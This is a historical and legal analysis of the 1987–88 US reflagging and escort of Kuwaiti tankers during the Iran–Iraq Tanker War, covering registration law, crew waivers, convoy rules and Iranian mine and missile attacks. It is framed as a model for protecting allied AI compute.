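# The 1987–88 reflagging of Kuwaiti tankers as a model for protecting allied AI compute

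## The Tanker War and Kuwait's request for protection

In 1987 the United States registered eleven Kuwaiti tankers as American ships, and in July its Navy began escorting them through the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. Both attacked merchant ships, and Iran had begun to single out those that traded with Kuwait. The escort mission, Operation Earnest Will, continued into 1988.

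Reflagging means moving a ship from one country's register to another's. A ship takes the nationality of its country of registration, called the flag state, and is subject to that country's law. The flag state may defend the ship as one of its own. Through reflagging, Kuwait gained a claim to US Navy protection while keeping its oil trade.

Reflagging Kuwait's tankers raised the question of whether a state can protect an ally's asset by making that asset its own. The question is relevant again because of compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. In March 2026, strikes hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. A data center depends for its safety on its host state, the country where it is located, and a small host state may look to a patron, a stronger state that promises to protect an ally or its assets. A patron that threatens to respond to an attack on its ally is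 practicing extended deterrence. The enemy may doubt, however, that the patron would fight over someone else's property. The United States tried to remove that doubt by reflagging the tankers, which made them legally American.

### Why Iraq and Iran attacked merchant ships

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and Iran soon disabled Iraq's oil terminals on the Gulf. In 1981 Iraq began attacking ships going to or from Iranian ports at the northern end of the Gulf. In March 1984 it stepped up these attacks and extended them south to Kharg Island, where tankers loaded Iranian oil. Two months later Iran began attacking ships too.

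Iraq attacked shipping in the Gulf because it was not winning the land war. In his Senate testimony as under secretary of state, *U.S. Policy in the Persian Gulf and Kuwaiti Reflagging*, Armacost (1987) explained that Iraq faced a country with three times its population and wanted to regain at sea the momentum it had lost on the ground. Iraq also wanted to cut the income that paid for Iran's armies. *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report, states that oil exports earned about 90 percent of Iran's foreign exchange and that virtually all of them went through the Gulf.

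Iran could not retaliate in kind because Iraq's oil now left by pipeline through Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and merchant ships no longer called at Iraq's Gulf ports. The Senate staff noted that Iraq had escalated only after moving most of its exports to pipelines. Iran instead attacked neutral ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, two countries that helped finance Iraq and let cargo for Iraq land at their ports.

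The most widely published count of the attacks, reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988), runs as follows. Other counts differ considerably.

| Year | Ships attacked by Iraq | Ships attacked by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 | 0 |
| 1982 | 22 | 0 |
| 1983 | 16 | 0 |
| 1984 | 53 | 18 |
| 1985 | 33 | 14 |
| 1986 | 66 | 45 |
| 1987 | 88 | 91 |

These numbers were a small share of the traffic, which Armacost put at under 1 percent of the ships passing through the Gulf. For the first few years of the Tanker War, shippers treated the attacks as a routine business risk. Insurance rates rose and then settled, crews were still available, and oil prices fell by half between the start of the war and 1987.

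Any scheme that relies on a flag can influence only attackers who look for it, and Iran and Iraq differed in this respect. Iranian crews generally took care to identify a ship before they fired, whereas Iraqi pilots at least sometimes fired on a radar contact they had not seen. On May 17, 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 of its crew, in what both governments called an accident.

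Iran also cared more about where a ship was going than whose ship it was. The United Nations listed 340 attacks by both sides from 1984 to 1987. Of these, 61 were on Liberian-flag ships and 41 on Panamanian ones, but only eight were on Kuwaiti-flag ships. Foreign ships carried most of Kuwait's trade, so reflagging some of Kuwait's own tankers would cover those tankers but leave much of the trade that Iran was trying to frighten off as exposed as before.

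### Why Iran singled out Kuwait

Kuwait had sided with Iraq almost from the start of the war, despite Iraq's past claims to Kuwaiti territory, because its rulers feared the revolutionary government in Tehran more. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia gave Iraq billions of dollars. The Senate staff found that Kuwait also let arms for Iraq pass through its ports and let Iraqi aircraft cross its airspace on their way to attack Iran. Armacost acknowledged the financial aid and the use of the port, but pointed out that the agreement opening the port to Iraqi cargo dated from 1972, well before the war.

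According to the administration, Iran began deliberately targeting ships sailing to or from Kuwait in September 1986. Groups inspired by Iran also stepped up sabotage inside Kuwait. Iran said openly that it wanted Kuwait to stop paying Iraq and unloading Iraqi goods. Armacost said Iran also wanted to use the same method on the other Gulf monarchies once it had worked on Kuwait. Iranian troops had also come uncomfortably close to Kuwait, capturing the Faw peninsula at Iraq's southern tip in February 1986 and nearly taking the Iraqi city of Basra the following winter.

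It is unclear how sudden the 1986 change was. The Heritage Foundation's *High Stakes for the U.S. in the Persian Gulf*, a defense of the reflagging plan, reported that 26 of the 35 ships Iran had attacked since September 1986 were sailing to or from Kuwait. The Senate staff, however, gave the same two figures for the first two years of the Tanker War. If the staff's dates are right, Iran had been aiming mainly at Kuwait's trade since 1984, and the change in 1986 was in the pace of its attacks.

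The pressure deterred Kuwait's customers. Its oil minister and officials of the Kuwait Oil Tanker Company, the state firm that ran the fleet, told the Senate staff that the country was losing money. Tankers and crews had become harder to hire, and the Japanese seamen's union refused to serve on Kuwaiti tankers. Oil was plentiful in 1986, so buyers could easily go elsewhere. Kuwait kept its policy toward Iraq and began looking for a protector.

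### The approach to Moscow and Washington

Kuwait turned first to its neighbors. On November 1, 1986, it raised the safety of its shipping at a summit of the Gulf Cooperation Council, its association with five other Arab monarchies. The other members felt they lacked the means to help and did not object to Kuwait seeking help elsewhere.

Three days later the press revealed that the United States had secretly sold arms to Iran in exchange for hostages. *The Persian Gulf and the U.S. Naval Presence* (Collier, Gallis and colleagues, 1987), a briefing by Congress's research service, records what Richard Murphy, an assistant secretary of state, later told Congress about Kuwait's response. He said that Kuwait went to the Soviet Union in mid-November, a few weeks before it approached the Americans, and that the timing was "not coincidental". Kuwait had just learned that the United States had sold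 weapons to its enemy, so it had reason to want a second protector.

The approach to Washington began as paperwork. Weinberger (1987), in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*, set out the dates as Secretary of Defense:

- On December 10, 1986, the tanker company asked the US Coast Guard what it would take to register ships in the United States. The Coast Guard handled the letter as routine.
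- On January 13, 1987, Kuwait's government put the real question to the American embassy: would the Navy protect reflagged Kuwaiti ships as it did other American ones? The embassy also learned that Kuwait had a similar offer from Moscow.
- On January 29 Washington replied that Kuwait could reflag its ships or charter American ones if it met the usual requirements. A week later it added that the Navy's mission was to protect all US-flag ships as far as its available forces allowed.
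- In late February Iran test-fired a Silkworm, a Chinese-made anti-ship missile with the range to cover the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet. Washington also learned that the Soviets had agreed to reflag and protect five Kuwaiti tankers.
- On March 2 the tanker company asked to put six ships under the American flag. The other five were to go to the Soviets.
- On March 7 the United States offered to protect all eleven. Kuwait signaled its acceptance three days later and confirmed it on April 2.

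The tanker company's officials gave the Senate staff a different account. They said Kuwait had approached both powers at once, in September 1986, and had asked the Americans only for a flag, because they did not believe Iran would dare to attack a ship that flew it. The Soviets, they said, first offered to charter out their own tankers but had none large enough. When the Kuwaitis suggested reflagging, Moscow agreed to reflag all eleven as a one-time exception. Weinberger offered both the flag and naval protection for the whole group only after Washington heard of these talks.

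Weinberger's entry for January 13 is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kuwait never asked for escorts. But the accounts agree that a request American officials had treated as routine became urgent when they saw that Moscow might protect the tankers instead. Officials elsewhere in the Gulf admired the maneuver and, according to the Senate staff, generally saw Kuwait's turn to Moscow as a feint to draw the Americans in.

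Despite the American offer, Kuwait chartered three Soviet tankers in April, which the Soviet navy could escort. Weinberger said the charter was for one year, while a Soviet spokesman cited in MEES's *USSR Confirms Charter of Three Soviet Oil Tankers to Kuwait* said it was for an initial three years. Armacost explained that Kuwait wanted to keep a balance in its foreign policy and to involve as many permanent members of the UN Security Council as it could. Kuwait also approached China, and in July it asked Britain to reflag some of its tankers. The United States had made its offer partly to shut the Soviets out, and it failed to do so.

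The Soviet charter was also an early test of whether a superpower's flag would protect a tanker. In May, weeks after the charters began and two months before the first American convoy, one of the three tankers struck a mine near Kuwait while a Soviet frigate was escorting it. Whoever laid the mine did not need to know which ship would hit it or what flag it flew.

### What the administration wanted

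After the attack on the *Stark*, the Senate voted 91 to 5 and the House 302 to 105 to require a report on the reflagging plan before the Navy carried it out. Weinberger delivered the report in mid-June 1987.

Weinberger named three American interests in the Gulf. The first was oil. By his figures, the region held some 70 percent of the world's proven reserves, and in 1986 it supplied about 60 percent of the oil Japan consumed, 30 percent of Western Europe's and 6 percent of America's. He argued that a Gulf shortage would hurt the United States despite its small share, because oil trades on a single world market and a shortage anywhere raises the price for everyone. The second interest was the security of the friendly Gulf monarchies, which Iran was trying to intimidate. The third was keeping the Soviet Union from becoming the region's protector. The Soviets exported oil and didn't need the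 Gulf's, he wrote, so they could only want a presence there to control its flow to others.

Those reasons to care about the Gulf do not all explain why eleven particular ships needed an American flag, and Weinberger conceded that the war had not yet significantly affected oil shipments or prices. Armacost, testifying the day after the report's date, admitted that the administration had blurred the distinction between its interests in the Gulf and its reasons for the reflagging. He tied the reflagging itself to just two goals, helping Kuwait withstand Iran's pressure and limiting the Soviet presence. On this account, the tankers mattered chiefly as a signal to Iran, the Gulf states and Moscow.

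Weinberger insisted that the signal was limited. The Navy would treat the eleven tankers exactly as it treated other US-flag ships, and it had no plan to guard ships under other flags. He said the protection was not part of an "open-ended unilateral American commitment" to defend all neutral shipping. The Navy would add three warships to its small standing force in the Gulf. Registration also gave Washington control over the tankers' movements, so it could guarantee that they carried no war supplies. The plan accompanied a larger diplomatic effort to end the war through the Security Council, which Weinberger regarded as the only lasting remedy.

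Weinberger rated the danger to American warships as low and the danger to the ships they escorted as moderate. He based this on the Navy's record. For four years it had escorted between four and ten US-flag merchant ships a month through the Gulf, and neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked one. That was a fair reason for confidence, though the earlier ships had not belonged to a country that Iran was trying to coerce. He did allow for sabotage and other attacks that Iran could deny.

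His case for a limited commitment faces a problem common to extended deterrence. A patron can limit how many assets it covers, but once it has publicly promised to protect them, it has much less control over how much of its reputation depends on doing so. The promise covered eleven ships, yet he warned in the same report that backing out at that point would make the Gulf states doubt American commitments in general and would signal to Iran and the Soviets that American interests in the Gulf were no longer vital.

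### The critics in Congress

Many members of Congress thought the administration had picked a side without admitting it. The United States was officially neutral, but as Collier and colleagues summarized the complaint, the Navy would protect the trade of a country that supported Iraq while ships bound for Iran remained open to Iraqi attack. Armacost answered that Kuwait was not fighting and that even Iran did not formally call it a belligerent. His reply was legally sound but did little to change how Iran saw the policy, and he said in the same testimony that the United States did not want Iran to win.

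This raised fears that the United States would be dragged into the war. At a House hearing in June, members questioned Weinberger for more than two hours about the risk of an Iranian attack. He told them that Iran had carefully avoided threatening American ships and that he expected it to keep doing so, then denied that the plan depended on Iranian restraint. The Press reported in *Growing opposition to Gulf policy* (1987) that opponents that week accused the administration of playing "dare and double dare" with Tehran. Jimmy Carter, who as president had declared the Gulf a vital American interest, told Reagan's national security adviser in July that he found the escorts "rather provocative", according to the adviser's notes in the White House's *Briefing of President Carter* (1987).

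The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff published the most complete case against the policy in November 1987, after touring the region and seeing the first convoys. Their central argument was that the US Navy had become, in effect, a hostage to Iraqi war policy. Iraq had started the Tanker War and Iran mostly struck back, so each Iraqi attack on Iranian shipping raised the odds of an Iranian reprisal against the Americans. Events that year gave this argument some support. Iraq paused its attacks after the *Stark* incident and again for several weeks from July 20, and both times Iran held back from open attacks. But Iran was also trying to force Kuwait to stop supporting Iraq, and it had a motive to continue that campaign whatever Iraq did at sea.

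The staff also disputed the administration's stated reasons. On oil, they calculated that by the end of 1987 pipelines could carry 6.3 million of the 9.2 million barrels the Gulf exported each day, so closing the strait would threaten only 9 percent of the oil used by the United States, Western Europe and Japan. That was an estimate of capacity, and their own tables showed pipelines carrying just 1.9 million barrels a day in 1986, against 7.6 million by ship. Their argument about freedom of navigation was stronger. Ships made more than 600 passages through the Gulf each month, and a guarantee for eleven tankers could hardly secure them all. The staff also thought the Gulf monarchies distrusted Moscow too deeply to give it much of a foothold. Armacost, however, worried that a Soviet navy guarding most of Kuwait's oil would have needed ports, and that the Gulf states would have come under great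 pressure to provide them.

The staff concluded that the decision was really driven by haste to outbid Moscow and to repair the credibility lost through the secret arms sales to Iran. Collier and colleagues reported that the Gulf states also had doubts, worrying that the Americans would provoke Iran, tire of the commitment and leave them worse off than before.

Cost and burden-sharing were also concerns. Japan and Western Europe used far more Gulf oil than the United States did, but in May the NATO allies had refused to join a combined military mission. Even Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader and a firm defender of the plan, complained that the allies were supplying only "good rhetoric".

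Congress tried to delay the reflagging but did not stop it. On July 8 the House voted 283 to 126 against banning it, then 222 to 184 in favor of delaying it for 90 days. In the Senate, majorities voted three times to end debate on proposals to delay it, but fell short of the sixty votes they needed. The first two tankers raised the American flag on July 21, and their convoy set out the next day.

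## How Kuwaiti tankers became American ships

The flag-raising on July 21 followed three months of paperwork and inspections. In 1987 a ship qualified for American registration, which the law calls "documentation", if it had an American owner, an American captain and a Coast Guard certificate. Weinberger noted that about fifty foreign merchant ships had switched to the American flag in recent years, so the procedure was familiar.

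Owners usually change flags to save money, but the Kuwait Oil Tanker Company told the Coast Guard in April that its reasons were "political", according to Mertus (1988), in *The Nationality of Ships and International Responsibility*, a law review comment on the case. There were a few precedents. American ships sailed under the Portuguese flag during the War of 1812 to get past the British blockade, and English owners registered ships in small German principalities during the Napoleonic Wars to avoid capture. Those owners hoped a foreign flag would hide their ships from an enemy, whereas Kuwait wanted American warships to protect its tankers.

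### An American company as owner

A Kuwaiti company could not register a ship in the United States, so Kuwait incorporated an American company, Chesapeake Shipping, Inc., and transferred the eleven tankers to it. The Kuwait Oil Tanker Company owned Chesapeake indirectly. Mertus called Chesapeake a "paper company". Its listed address was care of a corporate services firm that could not supply details of Chesapeake's executives, and a separate company in Houston recruited the crews.

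This was legal because a corporate shipowner's citizenship depended on who formally ran the company. Chesapeake had to be organized under American law, and its chief executive, its chairman and a majority of its directors had to be American citizens. For a ship trading overseas, the shareholders could all be foreign. Ships carrying goods between American ports faced stricter rules and had to be American-built, which would have ruled out the tankers, at least three of which were built in Japan.

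Congress soon decided that a similar test was too weak for fishing boats. MarineLink's *Effects On The U.S. Fishing Industry By The Anti-Reflagging Act Of 1987* explains that foreigners could previously own all the stock of a company whose boats fished in American waters, as long as Americans held the top posts. In January 1988 Congress began requiring American citizens to hold a majority of the voting shares in such companies. It did not extend that requirement to merchant ships in foreign trade, so Chesapeake could remain Kuwaiti-owned.

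The exception was that Americans would have to own a majority of the company if the United States went to war or the president declared a national emergency. The administration justified its waivers for the tankers as "national defense", which did not trigger this requirement. But according to a House committee memorandum cited by Mertus, declaring a national emergency would trigger it, and invoking the War Powers Act might too. Had the escorts led to open war with Iran, Kuwait might have had to give up its majority stake just when it most needed the American flag.

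### The inspections and what the government waived

Coast Guard officers met the tanker company on April 22 and 23 and found that the ships might fall short in many areas, including steering gear, fire protection, navigation equipment, electrical installation and ventilation. Inspectors began work in Kuwait on May 12 and had examined all eleven ships by mid-June. They had little time with each and concentrated on the main safety systems. The first two tankers passed on July 16, and the others followed through the summer and early fall.

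Many of the shortcomings concerned American rules that went further than international ones. The government gave the tankers one year to meet some of these, such as requirements for flares and lifesaving equipment, and two years to undergo inspections that required a drydock. The Federal Communications Commission gave them a year's exemption from American requirements for radio and telegraph equipment. The Coast Guard refused to waive the rules on life preservers or to overlook "manifestly unsafe conditions". It also refused to waive the main international conventions on safety at sea and on how heavily a ship may be loaded. Mertus concluded from the public documents that all eleven ships met international safety standards, but not every American one.

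A 1950 law, passed to speed military supplies to Korea, allowed the government to grant these waivers. The government had since used it 132 times, often for coastal voyages unrelated to war. If the Defense Department asked for a waiver, the Coast Guard had to grant it. Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft made the request on May 14, and the Coast Guard granted it on May 29.

Taft argued that reflagging was necessary to help the Navy protect the tankers. This fit poorly with the administration's public position that the Navy would protect them simply because they were American ships like any others. The government had first decided to protect the tankers and then relaxed the rules so that they could become American. Congress had provided for such waivers, so this does not make the registration invalid, but it weakens the claim that the tankers earned naval protection by meeting the ordinary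 standard.

### Who had to be American on board

Descriptions of the crew rules differ because Congress changed the law in January 1988. Weinberger wrote in June 1987 that a ship that stayed away from American ports could hire foreigners for every post except master, and he mentioned no waiver. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Vessel Repair; Six-Month Rule* (2000), a ruling on three of the tankers, describes a one-year national defense waiver of the citizenship requirements, dated February 9, 1988. The waiver covered everyone except masters and radio officers, and it applied only if the ship did not call at an American port.

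The old law had two gaps. The first concerned ordinary seamen, 75 percent of whom had to be citizens. The earlier wording, preserved in the notes to Title 46 of the U.S. Code, applied that rule only when a ship left an American port, so it never applied to ships that did not visit one. The second concerned officers, who had to be citizens wherever the ship sailed. If a ship lost an officer on a foreign voyage, a foreigner could fill the post until the ship first returned to an American port where a replacement was available. A tanker that never went to the United States could therefore keep foreign officers indefinitely. This exception covered every officer except the master, so the Coast Guard and the tanker company agreed, in a memorandum signed in May and June 1987, that each ship needed just one American.

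Congress closed both gaps in the *Commercial Fishing Industry Vessel Anti-Reflagging Act of 1987*, which became law on January 11, 1988. Despite its title, the act contained a section on crews that reached well beyond fishing boats:

- It applied the rule for ordinary seamen to American-registered ships wherever they sailed. All had to be citizens or permanent residents, and permanent residents could make up no more than a quarter.
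- It added the radio officer to the posts reserved for citizens.
- It let a foreigner stand in for a missing officer only until the ship reached the port where it could most quickly get an American replacement.

On February 9, the day before the new rule for ordinary seamen took effect, the secretary of defense asked for a waiver for the tankers, and the commandant of the Coast Guard granted it the same day. The Seafarers International Union had been urging its members to write in asking for jobs on the ships. The waiver let Chesapeake keep employing mostly foreign crews, though each ship now needed an American radio officer as well as an American master.

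The waiver exempted the reflagged tankers only if they stayed away from the United States. Coast Guard certificates for the three tankers in the customs ruling also said "operations in U.S. waters prohibited", partly because some of their equipment still did not meet American standards.

### What Washington gained

In return, Washington gained legal power over the ships, including control over their movements and cargo. That control mattered because a country at war has the right to stop neutral merchant ships and search them for contraband, meaning goods that would help the other side fight. Under Weinberger's plan, if Iran or Iraq tried to search a tanker, its American escort would certify that it carried no contraband. The Navy could certify this more credibly for ships under its own government's control than for ships under Kuwait's.

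Washington could also requisition the use of the tankers in a crisis or take ownership of them. Chesapeake needed the US government's permission to move them to another flag, so Kuwait could not on its own take its ships back when the danger passed or transfer them to the Soviets if it was unhappy with the Americans. Chesapeake also came under American tax and corporation law.

The customs ruling applied these obligations to three tankers that had never entered the United States. In 2000, thirteen years after the reflagging, the *Sea Isle City*, *Ocean City* and *Chesapeake City* still flew the American flag and belonged to Chesapeake, which wanted to bring them into American trade. The company asked whether it would owe the 50 percent duty that the United States charges on repairs done abroad to American ships. It argued that the tankers were a special case because they had been reflagged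 for national defense and the government itself had kept them out of American ports. The customs service disagreed and ruled that, when the ships arrived, it could charge duty on repairs made during their first six months under the American flag, in 1987 and 1988.

### Was the nationality genuine?

International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Supporters of the rule hoped it would restrict flags of convenience, the practice of registering ships in countries they have little connection to, to benefit from lenient laws. Typically a paper company in the flag state holds title to the ship, foreigners own the company, and the crew comes from anywhere. The Chesapeake arrangement had all these features, and Mertus thought the United States had little or no connection to the tankers. Weinberger still maintained that American rules on ownership, crews and inspection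 supplied the genuine link, and that no state, whether at war or not, could question the ships' nationality.

The disagreement is about what the link must consist of, which governments never settled. Wolfrum (1989) traced the rule's development in *Reflagging and Escort Operation in the Persian Gulf*. In 1955 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, proposed that other states need recognize a ship's nationality only if the flag state or its people owned most of the ship. Even this draft would have accepted as owner a company formed under the flag state's laws with its registered office there, so Chesapeake would probably have qualified. A year later the commission replaced the ownership test with the vaguer requirement of a "genuine link".

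Governments then weakened the rule further. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the phrase but dropped the commission's statement that recognition depended on it. It added a requirement that flag states exercise effective jurisdiction and control over their ships in "administrative, technical and social matters", but set no penalty for failing to do so. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention also left the link undefined. It allows a state that doubts whether a ship is under proper control to report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. Wolfrum concluded that no state could refuse to recognize another's registration or "look behind a ship's flag".

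The administration had a better case under the 1958 wording than one might expect, given that Chesapeake existed only on paper. That wording is about supervision, and the United States did supervise the tankers. It sent inspectors to Kuwait, enforced the international safety conventions and put an American in command of each ship. Its record was weakest on crewing, which Mertus considered the only area where it had set its obligations aside completely, although she accepted that the military escort made this reasonable.

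The best authority for the skeptics was Philip Jessup, an American judge on the World Court. In a separate opinion in 1970, he wrote that states need not recognize a ship's nationality unless the flag state had made sure of such things as management, ownership, jurisdiction and control. It would have been hard to show that the tankers met his standard on ownership. But Jessup was not writing for the court, and later rulings went the other way. Raina's *A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* describes two cases, decided in 1999 and 2014, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state may grant its nationality to a ship without first establishing a genuine link.

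Weinberger therefore claimed more than he needed to. Registration was enough to make the tankers American in peacetime, even if their other ties to the United States were weak. The United States had good reason to favor that rule, since American interests controlled about a third of the world's flag-of-convenience tonnage, according to a 1980 UN report that Mertus cites. U.S. treaties also recognized foreign ships by their registration papers, regardless of who owned them.

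Ships are unusual in this respect. Wolfrum pointed out that international law was generally moving toward requiring closer ties between states and the companies they sponsor. For example, a 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica required a company to be established and managed in its sponsoring state and under that state's effective control.

### When a belligerent may look behind the flag

A country at war may capture, and sometimes sink, enemy merchant ships, so their owners have a reason to register them under a neutral flag. Raina explains that the law of naval warfare therefore lets a belligerent look beyond a ship's registration when deciding whether it is an enemy ship. The *San Remo Manual* of 1995, a widely accepted restatement of that law, allows a ship's enemy character to be judged by its registration, ownership, charter or other criteria. Under the British military manual, a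 transfer to a neutral flag to avoid capture counts as genuine only if the enemy owner gives up ownership and control completely.

Kuwait had not done that. If Iran and Kuwait had been at war, Iran would have had a strong argument for treating the tankers as Kuwaiti, whatever flag they flew. Wolfrum answered that Iran was at war with neither Kuwait nor the United States, so the tankers were not enemy ships even if one disregarded the flag and treated them as Kuwaiti. That is a good answer, but it depends more on Kuwait's neutrality than on American registration. Weinberger's assurance that no belligerent could question the ships' nationality would have failed if Iran had gone to war with Kuwait, which was a real possibility while Iranian troops were fighting near Kuwait's border.

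The United States did not strictly need the new flag to defend the tankers. Wolfrum assumed that Washington had reflagged them to make the escorts legal, but he concluded that the United States could lawfully defend an ally's ships under the ally's own flag if the ally asked for help, as Kuwait could have done. Reflagging let the administration escort the tankers without taking on the defense of foreign shipping in general. In a case decided in 2003, the World Court considered the separate question of whether an attack on a reflagged tanker gave the United States a right of self-defense.

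The distinction between peace and war has since become less clear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Britain and Canada closed their ports to Russian ships, defined partly by who owned, operated or chartered them. The European Union mostly went by registration, though it also barred ships that had dropped the Russian flag after the invasion began. None of these governments was at war with Russia. Raina argues that they were right to consider more than the flag and that the Law of the Sea tribunal has misread the convention. A few port bans are limited evidence for such a large change in the law. Still, the American ban covered ships owned by Russian companies whatever flag they flew, and a similar ban on Kuwaiti ships might well have covered Chesapeake's tankers.

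### What made the tankers American

The ships' American nationality consisted of the following:

- Registration: each tanker had an American certificate of documentation, which US law treats as conclusive proof of nationality for international purposes.
- Ownership: an American corporation with American officers held title, but its shares belonged indirectly to the Kuwait Oil Tanker Company.
- Command: every ship had an American master, usually in charge of a foreign crew.
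- Jurisdiction: American safety, tax and corporation law applied, apart from the rules that the government had waived.
- Control: Washington could direct the ships' movements in the Gulf, keep contraband off them, requisition them and stop them from leaving the flag.

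## How the convoys worked and where attacks continued

The first two reflagged tankers, the supertanker *Bridgeton* and the gas carrier *Gas Prince*, left the Gulf of Oman for Kuwait on July 22, 1987, with three American warships. Two days later the *Bridgeton* hit a mine. By the end of the year, the Navy had escorted 56 ships through the Gulf on 23 voyages, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Iran attacked 59 ships between July and December, more than in any full year before 1987. Almost all of them were sailing without an American escort.

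### Inside a convoy

The Navy escorted merchant ships in small groups. Under Weinberger's plan, tankers and warships stayed in contact and sailed a moderate distance apart, while the warships searched the air and sea with electronic sensors. Other Navy ships patrolled the Gulf and could come to help. Each warship carried surface-to-air missiles and a Close-In Weapons System, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles at short range. Crews went to battle stations when passing through the Strait of Hormuz and whenever a ship or aircraft approached in a threatening way. Weinberger warned that no state of readiness could guarantee complete protection.

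The escorts also relied on surveillance from far outside the convoy. *Fighting Iran* (Mobley 2016), a CIA journal article based largely on declassified documents, reports that Washington asked Saudi Arabia to let American radar planes cover more of the Gulf, and that a specially equipped patrol aircraft was to fly ahead of each convoy. Photo analysts in Washington monitored 80 Iranian targets and sent the Navy two reports a night.

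### When the escorts could fire

The rules of engagement, which set out when American forces could shoot, gave the escorts two grounds for using force:

- **Hostile act:** an aircraft, ship or land-based weapon launches a missile, fires a gun or drops a bomb toward a ship.
- **Hostile intent:** someone threatens to use force imminently. Weinberger's examples were an aircraft or ship moving into a position from which it could fire, and a weapons radar locking on to a ship.

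The commander on the scene could decide that either had occurred and respond without asking Washington, using only as much force as it took to stop the threat. Anything more needed approval from the president or the secretary of defense. The rules covered only American forces and American-flag merchant ships. In October 1987 the administration reportedly turned down an informal request from the task force commander to help some ships under other flags.

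The rules of engagement covered hostile intent, so an escort did not have to wait for the first shot. This protected the convoys but made mistakes more likely in waters full of fishing boats and traders. On August 24 the destroyer *Kidd* fired warning shots at two boats that came near a convoy. When an Iranian warship approached later, another American ship moved into its path until it turned away. On November 1 a frigate mistook a fishing boat from the United Arab Emirates for an Iranian speedboat rushing at an American cargo ship and fired on it, killing one fisherman and injuring three.

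The definitions suited missiles, guns and bombs better than mines. Someone can lay a mine at night and be gone hours before a convoy arrives, so the escorts have nobody to shoot at. The Americans had to catch the minelayer at work to use their firepower against mining.

### What Washington expected in June 1987

Weinberger expected Iran to prefer deniable methods to open attacks on American-flag ships. He mentioned mines only as a threat to the approaches to Kuwaiti ports, where they were already a known danger. In *No Sense in Military Terms*, a study of why the operation escalated, Richer (2024) counted four tankers that hit mines near Kuwait in May and June.

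American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran would attack an escorted ship. The CIA expected it to keep looking for a chance to do so, even if that meant American retaliation. A successful attack would alarm the Gulf states and intensify debate in the United States, and Iran could expect that debate to weaken American resolve. The Pentagon's and State Department's intelligence arms considered such an attack unlikely. The agencies agreed that the new flag alone would not deter an attack on an unescorted ship. Mobley reports that a senior intelligence officer recorded that view in early June, before any of the tankers had changed flags.

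When a House committee asked about the disagreement, the CIA replied that it was largely a matter of wording, since the CIA's forecast covered a year and the Pentagon's covered two months. But the *Bridgeton* hit a mine less than six weeks after the date of Weinberger's report, within the Pentagon's two-month period. Weinberger was right that Iran preferred deniable methods, but he underestimated how well they could work against a convoy.

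### The mining of the *Bridgeton*

A few hours before the explosion on July 24, Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American force in the Gulf, received a report of Iranian activity on Farsi Island, close to the convoy's route. Iran had launched attacks from Farsi before. Bernsen expected small boats and slowed the convoy so that it would pass the island in daylight.

The *Bridgeton* hit a mine about 20 miles west of Farsi. Declassified CIA reports say that divers from the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from Iran's regular navy, had used speedboats to lay mines there in the dark. Mobley counts this among the incidents preceded by an intelligence warning, but Bernsen said the warning led him to prepare for the wrong weapon.

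The damaged tanker continued, and its escorts fell in behind it because its huge hull could survive a mine better than theirs. Richer notes that they did this even though Saudi minesweepers had swept the route ahead. The warships could shoot down aircraft and sink speedboats, but they relied on the tanker to shield them from mines. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later conceded that the Navy had not patrolled the route well enough beforehand.

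The United States did not retaliate but began assembling minesweepers and helicopters for the Gulf. On August 10 a tanker chartered by an American firm hit a mine off Fujairah, in the Gulf of Oman, near where convoys gathered before entering the strait. A supply ship sank in the same minefield. No weapon damaged an American-escorted convoy again, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

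### The capture of the *Iran Ajr*

In September, American photo analysts noticed signs that Iran was preparing to lay more mines. Intelligence agencies began monitoring the communications of the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian landing craft that was well outside its usual patrol area, and the Navy followed it for two or three days. On the night of September 21, Army helicopter pilots flying from a Navy frigate saw the *Iran Ajr*'s crew dropping what looked like mines into an anchorage northeast of Bahrain, and Bernsen ordered the pilots to fire.

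Navy commandos boarded the ship the next day and found ten mines. Americans rescued 26 of the crew; three others were reported killed and two missing. Iran said the ship was only carrying mines to a base in the northern Gulf. But messages on board described it as a "special mission unit", and one asked for approval to carry out an operation at 11 p.m. in the area where the helicopters later found the ship.

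The captured mines also helped link Iran to other attacks. Iran had copied an old Russian design, but its production methods left recognizable differences, and each mine carried a stenciled serial number. American naval analysts identified mines of the same type in the fields off Kuwait in May and in the Gulf of Oman in August. Iran had tried to blame Iraq for these mines but could no longer do so plausibly.

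The U.S. Naval Institute reported that the mining apparently tapered off or stopped after the capture. This is some evidence that exposure deterred Iran for a time, but not permanently. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, which apparently had no warning of a minefield. Iran also had other weapons, and when one tactic failed or met an effective defense, it generally tried another.

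### The missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*

American planners had worried most about Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could sink a large merchant ship. The CIA estimated that a single Silkworm had up to a 70 percent chance of hitting an unprotected ship of medium size or larger, and expected little or no warning of a launch. Planners feared an attack in the Strait of Hormuz, where every convoy had to pass within range. But Iran first fired the missiles in September 1987 from the Faw peninsula, which it had captured from Iraq, at the other end of the Gulf. Its targets were Kuwait's coast and offshore oil terminals.

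On October 15 a Silkworm missile hit the *Sungari*, anchored about nine miles off the Kuwaiti oil port of Mina al-Ahmadi. The next day another hit the *Sea Isle City*, one of the eleven reflagged tankers, in the same area, injuring 18 people, including the American master. The tanker had finished its escorted voyage and was in Kuwaiti waters, where, as Richer explains, American policy left Kuwait to protect all ships, whatever their flag. A later Silkworm hit the oil terminal that both ships had been waiting to use.

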